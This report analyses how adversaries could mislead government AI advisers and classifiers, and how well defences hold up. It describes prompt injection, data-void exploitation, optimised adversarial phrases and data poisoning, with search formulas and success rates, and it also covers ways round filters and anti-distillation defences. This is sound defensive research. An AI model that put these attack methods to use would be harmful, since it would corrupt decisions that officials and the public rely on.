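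They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safeguards, and for confusing answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it as disinformation. The last criticism is hard to judge because NewsGuard reported debunked answers separately, so the dispute would be about how it sorted individual answers.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Three of Alyukov and colleagues' 13 questions concerned well-known claims that major media had already debunked. All 34 citations of the network came from the other ten, narrower questions, and about 11% of the answers to those questions cited it. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network's sites because they find no better sources, and that ordinary users are unlikely to encounter these citations because they seldom ask highly specific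 questions about poorly covered topics.

This is less reassuring for a government, since asking such questions is an intelligence analyst's job. The distinction between grooming and data voids also matters little when an attacker invents an event. No reliable source covers something that never happened, so the attacker creates the void and fills it at the same time. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create data voids artificially.

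Some of the errors may be unrelated to the network. By their figures, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet Copilot produced almost all the citations of the network. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found a similarly low citation rate in 2026. They counted more than 800,000 articles on the network's German site in three years, but chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Citation counts can miss claims that reach chatbots through Wikipedia or another site, so these low rates don't establish how much influence the network has.

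A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. Pplware reports that when France 24 asked Copilot about a false story that a Danish student had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flying school, Copilot rejected it in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene. An attacker who tests an attack in one language could therefore badly misjudge the answer an analyst will get in another.

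None of these studies tested a government system, and none reports a case in which the network changed an official assessment. An ExecutiveGov article on poisoned data mentions both the network and GenAI.mil but gives no evidence that the network affected GenAI.mil. An opinion piece from CEPA, a Washington think tank, opens with an imaginary scene in which officials watch an AI system wrongly confirm that an adversary has broken a ceasefire.

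### From summary to briefing

The most relevant test for a military adviser concerned claims about the war in Ukraine and other topics that only Kremlin-aligned sites covered. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the disinformation research group GDI collected 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

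These headline figures include answers that repeated a claim and then warned the reader about it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. Therefore, about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's would mislead a reader outright.

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says did not happen. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. An attacker can measure this variation by asking a public model the same question hundreds of times, and can rewrite the planted page until fewer answers include a warning. The result may not apply to an adviser with standing instructions to distrust foreign state media.

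GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results. The sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 matched answers when they weren't blocked, and for one when they were. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. This suggests that blocking known sites doesn't necessarily remove their claims, though the sample is too small to show that blocking was useless.

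An analyst may then copy the summary into a briefing. Claude's warning about Volnoye helps only if the analyst keeps it, because a colleague who reads "Russia has reportedly taken Volnoye" can't tell that every source was Russian. The attacker can have its own model condense the summary into a briefing and see whether the warning disappears. But the attacker can't test what the analysts will do, since they may know the village, check a satellite picture or leave the item out.

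### Text that acts as an instruction

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or PDF by writing it in tiny or white letters, according to a Marine Corps Times article on the military risks. In one demonstration, a researcher hid an instruction in a document about horses. When a user asked OpenAI's AI browser to analyse the document, the browser produced a phrase chosen by the researcher instead of an analysis. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, has called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem".

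An analyst who opens a document and finds an injected instruction to an AI system knows at once that something is wrong, whereas a false report looks like an ordinary article and the analyst has to check whether it is true. But the analyst may never open the document containing the instruction if the summary looks sensible.

The attacker can test on a public model whether a given instruction works, but can't see whether the defender's software strips hidden text, marks outside documents as untrusted or limits what the model can do.

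### A phrase found by questioning the target

An attacker can also search for text that changes a model's answer without ordering it to do anything. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns decisions instead of text. A developer supplies a question with a fixed set of answers, and Jev reads a document and returns a probability for each answer in about 0.3 seconds. An agency could use such a model to sort incoming files, for example to flag grant applications that mention a foreign institution. The tests used public data such as emails, news stories and patents.

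They first tried common prompt injections in emails, where Jev had to decide whether each email mentioned a machine-learning course. The injections included direct orders to give the wrong answer and a forged copy of Jev's own output. None changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests, each comparing an email with and without the injection. Five of these strategies also failed on the study's 11 other datasets.

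The researchers then searched for a short phrase that would turn a correct "yes" into a "no" when added to the end of a document. They banned words related to the question's subject, so that the correct answer stayed the same. In each round, a program made 64 new phrases by swapping, adding and deleting words, sent them to Jev, and kept the 16 best found so far. To find one phrase that worked on many documents, it looked for

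$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{|s| \le 32} \; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \Pr\big(f(x_i + s) = \text{no}\big)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$ are ten documents for which "yes" is correct, and $|s|$ is the length of the phrase in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The formula uses the target model $f$, not a surrogate $g$. The search checked Jev's probabilities after every attempt, so the result is not evidence of transfer between models.

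On nine of the datasets, one phrase per dataset changed the answer for 114 of 264 documents (43%) that were not used in the search. The rate ranged from 10% for news stories and scientific abstracts to 67% for patents. A neutral note changed none of the answers. The search could try up to 5,000 phrases on ten documents each, for a total of 50,000 queries. This would cost about $2.50 at the price Liu and colleagues paid for their searches on single emails.

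Some phrases also worked when the question changed. The researchers tried each of the nine phrases on the other eight datasets, each with its own question. On average, a phrase changed 18% of the answers. The best one changed 90% to 100% in five other tasks, including judging whether a news story was about sport and whether a patent was about chemistry. An attacker who finds such a phrase doesn't need to know the defender's question, as long as the defender uses the same model.

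That phrase came from a search on full-length scientific papers, and it changed only half of the answers on unseen papers. The documents in the five other tasks were shorter. A phrase that can change answers about a long paper may work more easily on a short text, much as suffixes from Llama 3.2 often worked on the less resistant Qwen.

Liu and colleagues also changed the phrases by removing or reordering words, and no altered version worked on more than 4% of documents. A phrase attack would therefore probably fail if someone translated, shortened or paraphrased the document before the model read it, though a false claim about a village can survive all of these steps. Phrase attacks suit a form or application that reaches the model word for word.

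If an agency uses the ordinary commercial version of Jev, anyone with an account can search for effective misleading text on the target model itself. The vendor can see those queries, however, and can replace the model. Replacing it may not help for long. *JevBreak* (2026) traces successful attacks with added text on Jev versions 1.13 and 1.14 and on five other models, which reported confidence of 0.85 to 1.00 in their wrong answers. The traces include one worked example per model, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

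### A phrase built on a surrogate

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Risks of Jev*, attacked the same commercial model without questioning it during preparation. They used Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a small open model, as the surrogate $g$. Since an attacker would not know the application's internal documents, they used 500 texts from a public dataset as stand-ins. With $t$ as the answer they wanted, their search was roughly

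$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{|s| \le 128} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \Pr\big(g(x_i + s) = t\big) \;-\; \lambda \cdot U(s)$$

where $M$ is the number of stand-in texts in the search and $U(s)$ is a penalty for unnatural wording. A language model proposed four new phrases in each of six rounds. The researchers then added the final phrase to 200 customer-service messages for each of three tasks: choosing which team should handle a request, deciding whether a customer wanted to cancel a subscription, and rating the severity of a fault. The table shows how often Jev gave the attacker's chosen answer.

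| Text added to the message | Team | Cancellation | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore the earlier text | 96.5% | 100% | 47.0% |
| Forged end of the task | 2.5% | 88.5% | 18.8% |
| False claim of authority or role | 93.5% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Persuasive appeal | 59.3% | 100% | 1.7% |
| False information written for each case | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |
| One phrase per task, built on the surrogate | 100% | 100% | 97.0% |

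The false information in the fifth row did just as well without any search on a surrogate, so these rates don't establish near-perfect transfer. The search saved the attacker from writing a new text for each message, and the table shows no other benefit.

Liu and colleagues further object that the phrase adds a new request from the user, which changes the message's meaning. If a complaint about a broken app ends with a question about a bill, the answer "billing" is no longer clearly wrong. The attack then resembles false content more than an adversarial example, and it would be no surprise if it worked on any model that understands the message. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the application's question and its possible answers, which a foreign state may have to guess.

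The difference in tasks may also explain why common injections worked here and failed in *FlipJev*. An added order doesn't change whether an email mentions a course, but it can change what a customer is asking for, so Jev may have treated the added text as part of the request.

Better surrogates than the one in this study are easy to get. On a set of decision tasks, *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports scores of 79.6 for Gemma 4 31B and 79.0 for Qwen3.6-27B, both open models without further training, and 80.1 for Jev. But similar scores don't guarantee similar mistakes. Researchers in *JevAdvBench* (2026) searched for attacks on Jev, then tried them once on open decision models. On one of these, Open-Jev-9B, the success rate ranged from 0% to 84.4% depending on the attack method. Transfer from an open model to Jev could be just as uneven for phrases that meet Liu and colleagues' stricter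 rule, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues did not test.

### Planting text in the training data

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute jointly studied data poisoning using the trigger word "sudo", a command that gives a computer user administrator rights. ExecutiveGov reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model "of any size" produce gibberish in response to this word, though the researchers can only have shown this for the sizes they tested.

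The study's 250 documents, far fewer than the Pravda network's six million articles, taught models to produce gibberish when they saw a trigger word. Teaching a model a false fact that millions of honest documents contradict is a different task, and Centrum.cz confuses the two when it cites the study as proof that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model. Gibberish could disrupt an adviser during a crisis, but officials would notice it immediately.

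Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested an attack closer to what a state would want. They trained NanoJev, a small open model that works like Jev, on 1,000 correct examples and 50 poisoned ones that paired a trigger with the attacker's chosen answer. The model then gave that answer in 76% to 98% of cases containing the trigger, depending on the trigger and the training method. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate was 93% to 100%. Accuracy on ordinary cases stayed above 90%, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

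The attacker in that experiment controlled the whole training process, as would an attacker whose compromised model a ministry downloads. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a vendor that happens to collect a planted web page. An attacker who releases a model can test it thoroughly first. One who plants a page can train a small model on the poisoned data, but can't see whether the vendor will collect the page, filter it out, or weaken its effect with later training. This attacker also has to plant the text before the vendor gathers its data, perhaps long before anyone knows which crisis the adviser will face.

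## Technical defences and how they hold up

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on attacks that mislead AI systems. One of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), dates from 2019 and was meant to produce defences. In a description quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), the agency warned that good defences might be much harder to develop than new attacks.

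According to DARPA's *GARD*, most existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and the agency wanted defences against broad categories of attack. In December 2021, DARPA gave outside researchers GARD's tools for testing defences (DARPA, 2021). The tools included a virtual testbed called Armory and "test dummies", sample defences built on common ideas.

In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director of a DARPA office, said that DARPA's GARD programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against digital noise and physical attacks. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office had received some of these defences and the programme was winding down. Turek gave no measurements, and a state-of-the-art defence can still fail most of the time.

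DARPA's next programme, SABER, will instead fund a red team that attacks battlefield AI with a combination of physical objects, misleading inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks are largely unknown. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the programme "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share its findings with the people who run the systems.

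SABER's exercises use a self-driving ground vehicle, which the red team tries to slow down, and a drone, whose missions it tries to make fail. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives the formula for the red team's score:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{performance under attack}}{\text{performance without attack}}$$

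$T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. If a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 12 km/h under attack, $P$ is 0.6. If $T$ and $C$ are also 0.6, $R$ is 1.67. The red team is supposed to raise $R$ by 40% over each series of experiments. It could do so without slowing the vehicle further, by cutting $T$ and $C$ to about 0.34 each. Officials who want to know how vulnerable the vehicle is would therefore need $P$ as well as $R$.

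These percentages are targets, and results may not come for some time. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced a 24-month programme in March, but some contracts came much later. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company that will develop physical attacks, announced a two-year contract in May. Contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so outsiders may never see the full results. SABER also excludes language models, so its results could apply to target recognition but not to AI advisers.

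### Training on adversarial examples

A developer can make a model more robust by adversarial training, which means showing it adversarial examples together with the right answers. At each step, the developer searches for the change that most misleads the current model and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the changed input:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le e} L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\,y\big)\Big]$$

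Adversarial training repeatedly solves the same problem as an attacker with white-box access, which is to find changes to an input that make the model err. This slows training, and the finished model usually does somewhat worse on unaltered inputs.

Adversarial training can also help the attacker. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared image classifiers that had received ordinary or adversarial training. They used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each trained both ways. With each surrogate, they altered 2,000 photographs by up to 16 steps per colour value, without querying the targets, and then measured how many the targets still classified correctly.

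| Surrogate's training | Accuracy of targets with ordinary training | Accuracy of targets with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial | 26.6% | 13.2% |

In this experiment, adversarial training protected a target model against attacks developed on an ordinary surrogate but made it more vulnerable to attacks developed on an adversarially trained one. The attacker chooses how to train the surrogate, and an adversarially trained surrogate worked better whether or not the target had been adversarially trained. Against such a surrogate, an adversarially trained target was half as accurate as one trained without this defence.

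Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different models to rely on similar features of a picture, so a change that disrupts those features in one model also disrupts them in others. This would fit O-Attack, which succeeded by changing the meaning that several surrogate models assigned to a photograph.

The comparison probably overstates the harm. The table gives accuracy only on altered photographs, so some of the errors are mistakes the targets would have made on the originals, and adversarially trained models usually make more of those. The models also learned to sort the same public collection of photographs, but a ministry's classifier and a foreign surrogate would not. Still, a defender should test an adversarially trained model against surrogates of both kinds.

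Developers often train language models on a fixed collection of known attacks instead of searching for new ones at every step. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, three of which used this kind of training. In their adaptive attacks, a program proposed texts, scored the defended system's response to each, and used the highest-scoring texts to propose more. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

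| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the document | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known injections | 100% |
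| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a document stops a model repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares the model's actions with and without the user's request | 95% |

The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, reported 2% on a standard set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training a model on a fixed set of attacks teaches it to resist those attacks and little else. KataGo's defences failed in the same way. Training that searches for new attacks at every step has made image classifiers robust, but only to the kinds of attack the search covers.

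A further difficulty with an AI adviser is that the training formula needs a correct answer $y$, and a crisis has no agreed correct answer. A ministry could instead train its adviser to give the same recommendation when an irrelevant detail changes. But someone would have to decide which details are irrelevant, and an adviser trained to ignore deadlines would also ignore a genuine ultimatum.

### Filtering inputs

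A filter is a separate program that checks each document before the model reads it and blocks anything suspicious. Nasr and colleagues tested three open filters, which are small language models trained on ordinary text and known attacks. The attacking program received each filter's verdict and confidence score, and used them to find texts that got past the filter and still misled the main model. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks.

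Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block many honest documents, and the rarer attacks are, the more honest documents it would block for each attack it stopped. Suppose one document in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 90% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of a million documents, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,999. An analyst who checked every flagged document would find about one attack in every 112, and might well start approving flagged documents without reading them.

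These tests are harsher than what a foreign ministry's filter would face from an attacker who cannot see its verdicts, because the attacks were practised against the defended system instead of being transferred from a similar one. But only one of the four filters, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. If a ministry used one of the other three, an attacker could practise on the same filter in private, just as it practises on a surrogate of the model.

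Filters of this type are also poorly suited to a state's most likely attack on an adviser, because they search for orders addressed to the model. A false report that a village has fallen contains no orders, and neither does an accurate report of a staged naval exercise. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

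### Keeping the model and its instructions secret

A government can withhold the name of its model, the instructions it gives the model and the documents the model retrieves. An attacker then has to guess them, and wrong guesses make an attack developed on a similar model less likely to work on the government's.

How much secrecy helps depends on the system. It helped little in RAND's test on a small image classifier, but it may help more with AI advisers, because a single standing instruction drastically changed one model's advice in Touchent's simulations.

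MELON defends against prompt injection by running the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request for a summary. If the model takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the instruction for that action probably came from the document the model was reading. The defence works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run. Nasr and colleagues' search beat it 76% of the time without a description of how it worked and 95% of the time with a full one, so secrecy protected the system in about one case in five.

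Any benefit disappears if the secret leaks, and the defender may not notice. An adviser gives the same answers the day after someone copies its instructions as it did the day before. Let $q$ be the probability of an undetected leak, and let $r_s$ and $r_l$ be the attack's success rates before and after it. The rate that the defender should expect is

$$r = (1-q)\,r_s + q\,r_l$$

In a hypothetical case where attacks succeed 10% of the time before a leak and 60% after it, and there is a one in five chance that a leak has happened, the expected success rate is 20%. A ministry that is confident in its secrecy would assume 10%.

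Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, which Nasr and colleagues trace to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Kerckhoffs accepted that a system needs a secret key, but wanted one that its users could change easily. An AI adviser's instructions are fairly close to such a key. A ministry can rewrite them every month, which limits how long a stolen copy stays useful, but it has to retest the adviser each time because new wording can change the advice. Replacing the model's weights is much more expensive.

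Secrecy also prevents independent researchers from finding faults in an AI adviser. SABER could at least show how much secrecy protects vehicles and drones, since DARPA plans to give its red team different amounts of information in different tests, from full access to none, and compare the results.

### Hindering copies

A vendor can try to stop attackers from distilling its model into a surrogate. It can block customers whose questions look suspicious, alter its answers to make them less useful for training, or hide in them a statistical mark that a copy would inherit. In October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested ten such defences in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*. They used the version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights as the target and trained copies from a version with 7 billion, usually on 1,000 questions and answers.

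How well a defence worked depended on how the attacker built the copy. Two programs for spotting suspicious customers detected a method that generates questions from templates and follow-ups, but they could barely distinguish normal traffic from questions taken from ordinary collections. ADS, which alters the answers, hindered the template method but had little effect on two others. Trace Rewriting, which also alters the answers, weakened the copies more consistently, but only modestly. The hidden marks often failed to appear in the copies.

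Rewriting the answers before training makes the attacker's copy worse. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues translated marked answers into French and back, one type of mark became weaker, but the copy's accuracy on standard tests fell from 58% to 49%. The similarity of its wording to the original's also fell, from 0.377 to 0.088, where 1 would be a perfect match. The loss of similarity matters more to an attacker who wants to practise on the copy before attacking the real system, because the copy has to respond as the original does, even if it is less accurate. Similar wording is only a rough guide to whether it does, and the benchmark didn't test whether attacks designed on the copies transferred to the original.

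Limiting how many questions an attacker can ask may not help much. In one benchmark, the simplest copying method was about equally accurate with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 answers from the target model, and the similarity between the copy's wording and the target's fell sharply at 10,000. The two models came from the same family, which probably reduced the number of questions needed.

Anthropic has accused attackers of spreading their questions over thousands of accounts so that no single account looks unusual. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for this case, called LADS. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a number called a seed fixes those random choices. LADS groups questions by meaning. Within each group, every account's first question gets the same seed, every account's second question gets another, and so on. An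 attacker who asks the same question from 50 new accounts therefore gets the same answer 50 times, while a customer with one account notices no difference.

With $K$ accounts that each ask $T$ questions, the attacker would normally have $KT$ separate answers to learn from. In the simplest version of LADS it has only $T$. The expected gap between a copy's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so the defence makes this gap larger by a factor of

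$$\frac{1/\sqrt{T}}{1/\sqrt{KT}} = \sqrt{K}$$

For 50 accounts that is about seven. In practice the effect was smaller. On a set of school mathematics problems, a small Llama model scored 43.6% before distillation, 73.4% after learning from ordinary answers and 62.7% after learning from answers protected by LADS. Across five tests of mathematics and programming, copies trained on protected answers kept between 56% and 81% of the improvement that ordinary answers gave.

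Diao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get round LADS by asking all its similar questions through one account, or by rewording them so that they fall into different groups. LADS does nothing to an account used on its own, and a method like JudgeStealer might need only one.

None of these defences helps a ministry that uses an open-weight model, because an attacker can download the same model. Hidden marks are also weak against a state, because the vendor has to query a suspected copy to find the mark. It can do this if a competitor sells the copy as a product, but an intelligence agency would keep its copy on its own computers, where the vendor can't query it.

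### Several models and several sensors

A government can also consult several models and compare their answers. Suppose that an attack fools each of three models 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, it fools all three $0.4^3 = 6.4\%$ of the time. If the models always make the same errors, it fools all three 40% of the time, and the extra models add nothing. To describe cases in between, let $c$ be the share of inputs on which the three models respond identically, and assume that their errors are independent on the rest:

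$$\Pr(\text{all three fooled}) = 0.4\,c + 0.064\,(1-c)$$

With $c$ at one half, the result is 23.2%.

Commercial models are likely to be near the bad end of this range. Their developers train them on much of the same public text and pictures, sometimes use the same ready-made image encoder, and in some cases distil one model from another. A mistake that comes from the shared data will then appear in all of them. The attacker can also choose which input to use. Even if an average attack fools all three models only 6.4% of the time, an attacker who can test 100 independent candidates on good surrogates of all three will almost certainly find one that works.

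Whether extra models help also depends on whether the attacker wants to trigger a false alarm with a decoy or prevent a true one with camouflage. The table gives each attack's chance of success if it fools each model 40% of the time.

| When the system raises an alarm | Decoy, independent errors | Camouflage, independent errors | Either attack, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models agree | 6.4% | 78.4% | 40% |
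| Two of the three agree | 35.2% | 35.2% | 40% |
| Any one model does | 78.4% | 6.4% | 40% |

A government that requires all three models to agree before accepting a detection is well protected against decoys if the models' errors are independent. But this also makes hiding much easier, because the attacker has to fool only one model. Requiring two of the three to agree works slightly better than using a single model against both attacks.

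Requiring all three models to agree also means the system misses more real threats, even when nobody is attacking the models. If each model detects 90% of threats and their errors are independent, all three detect only 72.9%, so the system misses about 27% of threats, compared with 10% for a single model. Warnings also come later because the system has to wait for the slowest model. If the three would raise the alarm after one, two and six hours, officials get no warning until the sixth hour.

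The ministry could instead have a person check every case where the models disagree. An attacker using either a decoy or camouflage would then have to fool all three models to avoid a check. The checks would take staff time, because three models that each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will disagree on 27% of ordinary cases. With one such question for each of the 340 strikes a day in the Iran war, staff would have to make about 92 checks a day.

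Different sensors are more independent of each other than different models are, because they measure different things. Paint that misleads a camera doesn't change an engine's temperature. SABER's ground vehicle may combine cameras, thermal imaging, laser ranging and radar, and DARPA has told its red team to consider effects on several sensors. Extra sensors cost money to fit and maintain, and a small drone can carry fewer than a ground vehicle.

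Sensors are no longer independent once their data passes through the same network. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, argues that people have focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and other parts around it. An intruder on a shared data link could alter the camera and thermal images together, which an attacker could not do by painting an object.

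### Checking where inputs come from

A digital signature can show that a file has not changed since a particular device or organisation signed it. The signer computes the signature from the file and a secret key, and any later change to the file, even to a single pixel, makes the signature invalid. If a drone signs its pictures as it takes them, checking the signatures will expose any picture altered on its way to the analysts, so an attack like O-Attack would fail on the military's own pictures.

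A digital signature guarantees only that a file has not been altered since it was signed. A drone will correctly sign a picture of a dummy tank, a foreign ministry can sign a misleading statement, and a staged naval exercise produces genuine satellite images. Signatures also help little with material from strangers, such as photographs on social media, because most of it is unsigned. An agency that rejected everything unsigned would lose much of the information it wants its software to read.

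For text, counting a claim's independent origins may be the more useful check. A system that traced the Pravda network's sites to one operator would count them as a single source, however many of them carried a story. But tracing is slow and imperfect, and GDI's small test suggests that false claims can survive even when known sites are blocked.

### Attacking one's own system first

The remaining defence is for the government's own red team to search for the attacks before an adversary does. Unlike any foreign team, it has access to the real target, including its instructions and files.

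A government red team with access to the AI adviser could measure transfer directly. The team would develop attacks on a public model, as a foreign state would, and then try them on the adviser. For crisis scenarios, this would provide the correlation $\rho$ between surrogate and target, which nobody has yet published. The team could repeat the test with the adviser's real instructions to see how much more often the attacks work, and therefore how much protection the government would lose if those instructions leaked. The test requires no new technology, and officials would learn more about their own risk from it than from any other defence discussed here.

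The red team needs people as well as software. On a selection of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in their competition collectively succeeded against all of them. The researchers recommend giving human testers full details of the defences. They also found that language models used to judge whether an attack has succeeded can be fooled, so people have to check the results.

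Finding attacks can take far more effort than fixing them, as in the nine-round Go experiment. An adversary also needs only one weakness the defenders missed. If a model has 1,000 exploitable weaknesses and the red team finds and fixes 900, an adversary searching independently could still find any of the other 100. Nasr and colleagues point out that testing can show a defence is broken but never prove it sound.

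A successful red team's records also have to be kept secret, because they contain working attacks on the government's own systems. The attacks have already been tested on the real target instead of a surrogate, so a thief would not need to test them first.

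## What happens when officials rely on the advice

The US military's near-boarding of a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, mentioned earlier as a case of ordinary error, shows how far officials can go in acting on a wrong answer. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Nobody has alleged that an adversary caused the mistake.

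### From a chatbot's answer to aircraft in the air

The episode began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot concluded from public and secret sources that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's four anonymous sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship.

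Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it and found the error. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Straits Times notes that CNN also did not specify where the ship was bound, so the published evidence does not show that the parts were going to Iran.

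The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. People who read a chatbot's answer on a screen know what produced it, but if they receive the same claim in a standard report, they will probably assume that an analyst has weighed the sources.

A person was involved at every stage. The analyst could have compared the answer with the manifest before sending the report, and the officials who received it could have immediately asked where it came from. The check that worked came near the end, perhaps because boarding a Chinese ship is an extreme step. A false report that only led the military to move a surveillance aircraft might never have been checked.

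### Experiments on automation bias

The largest experiment on automation bias in security decisions is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia, though the Chinese and Russian samples covered only cities. Participants did a military identification task, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

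This design makes it possible to measure two opposite mistakes. A simple way to define them is

$$\text{automation bias} = \Pr(\text{switches to wrong answer} \mid \text{first answer right, advice wrong})$$

$$\text{algorithm aversion} = \Pr(\text{keeps wrong answer} \mid \text{first answer wrong, advice right})$$

The group advised by a human analyst provides the comparison, since people also take bad advice from each other.

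Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias. People with the least experience were slightly averse to the algorithm, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make officials easier to mislead if it teaches them what an AI adviser can do but not how it fails.

In May 2025 Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared these respondents with 702 members of the earlier public sample of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to cognitive distortion and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

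The result is encouraging for the Army, but the comparison can't establish that military training was the reason, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets volunteered, and they took the survey about two years after the public did, by which time chatbots had become more familiar. They were also future officers answering a 12-minute survey. Participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst who starts by asking a chatbot has no first answer to defend.

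Several officials told CNN that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. This does not contradict the study, because it compared cadets with civilians of their own age, not with older officers.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a laboratory experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without one missed 3%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the students followed it 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

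Psychologists call these errors of omission and errors of commission. Camouflage relies on errors of omission, while a decoy or a false report relies on errors of commission. The students weren't trained analysts and no lives depended on their decisions, so the percentages can't be applied directly to a ministry.

Better software can make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose that one AI adviser is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch half of its errors, while a better one is wrong 1% of the time and its users catch a tenth. In ordinary use, the better adviser misleads officials in 0.9% of cases and the worse one in 5%. But when an attacker makes an adviser give a wrong answer, officials accept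 it 90% of the time from the better adviser and 50% from the worse one. An agency that measures only ordinary errors would not notice that the better adviser makes its officials more likely to accept an answer an attacker has corrupted.

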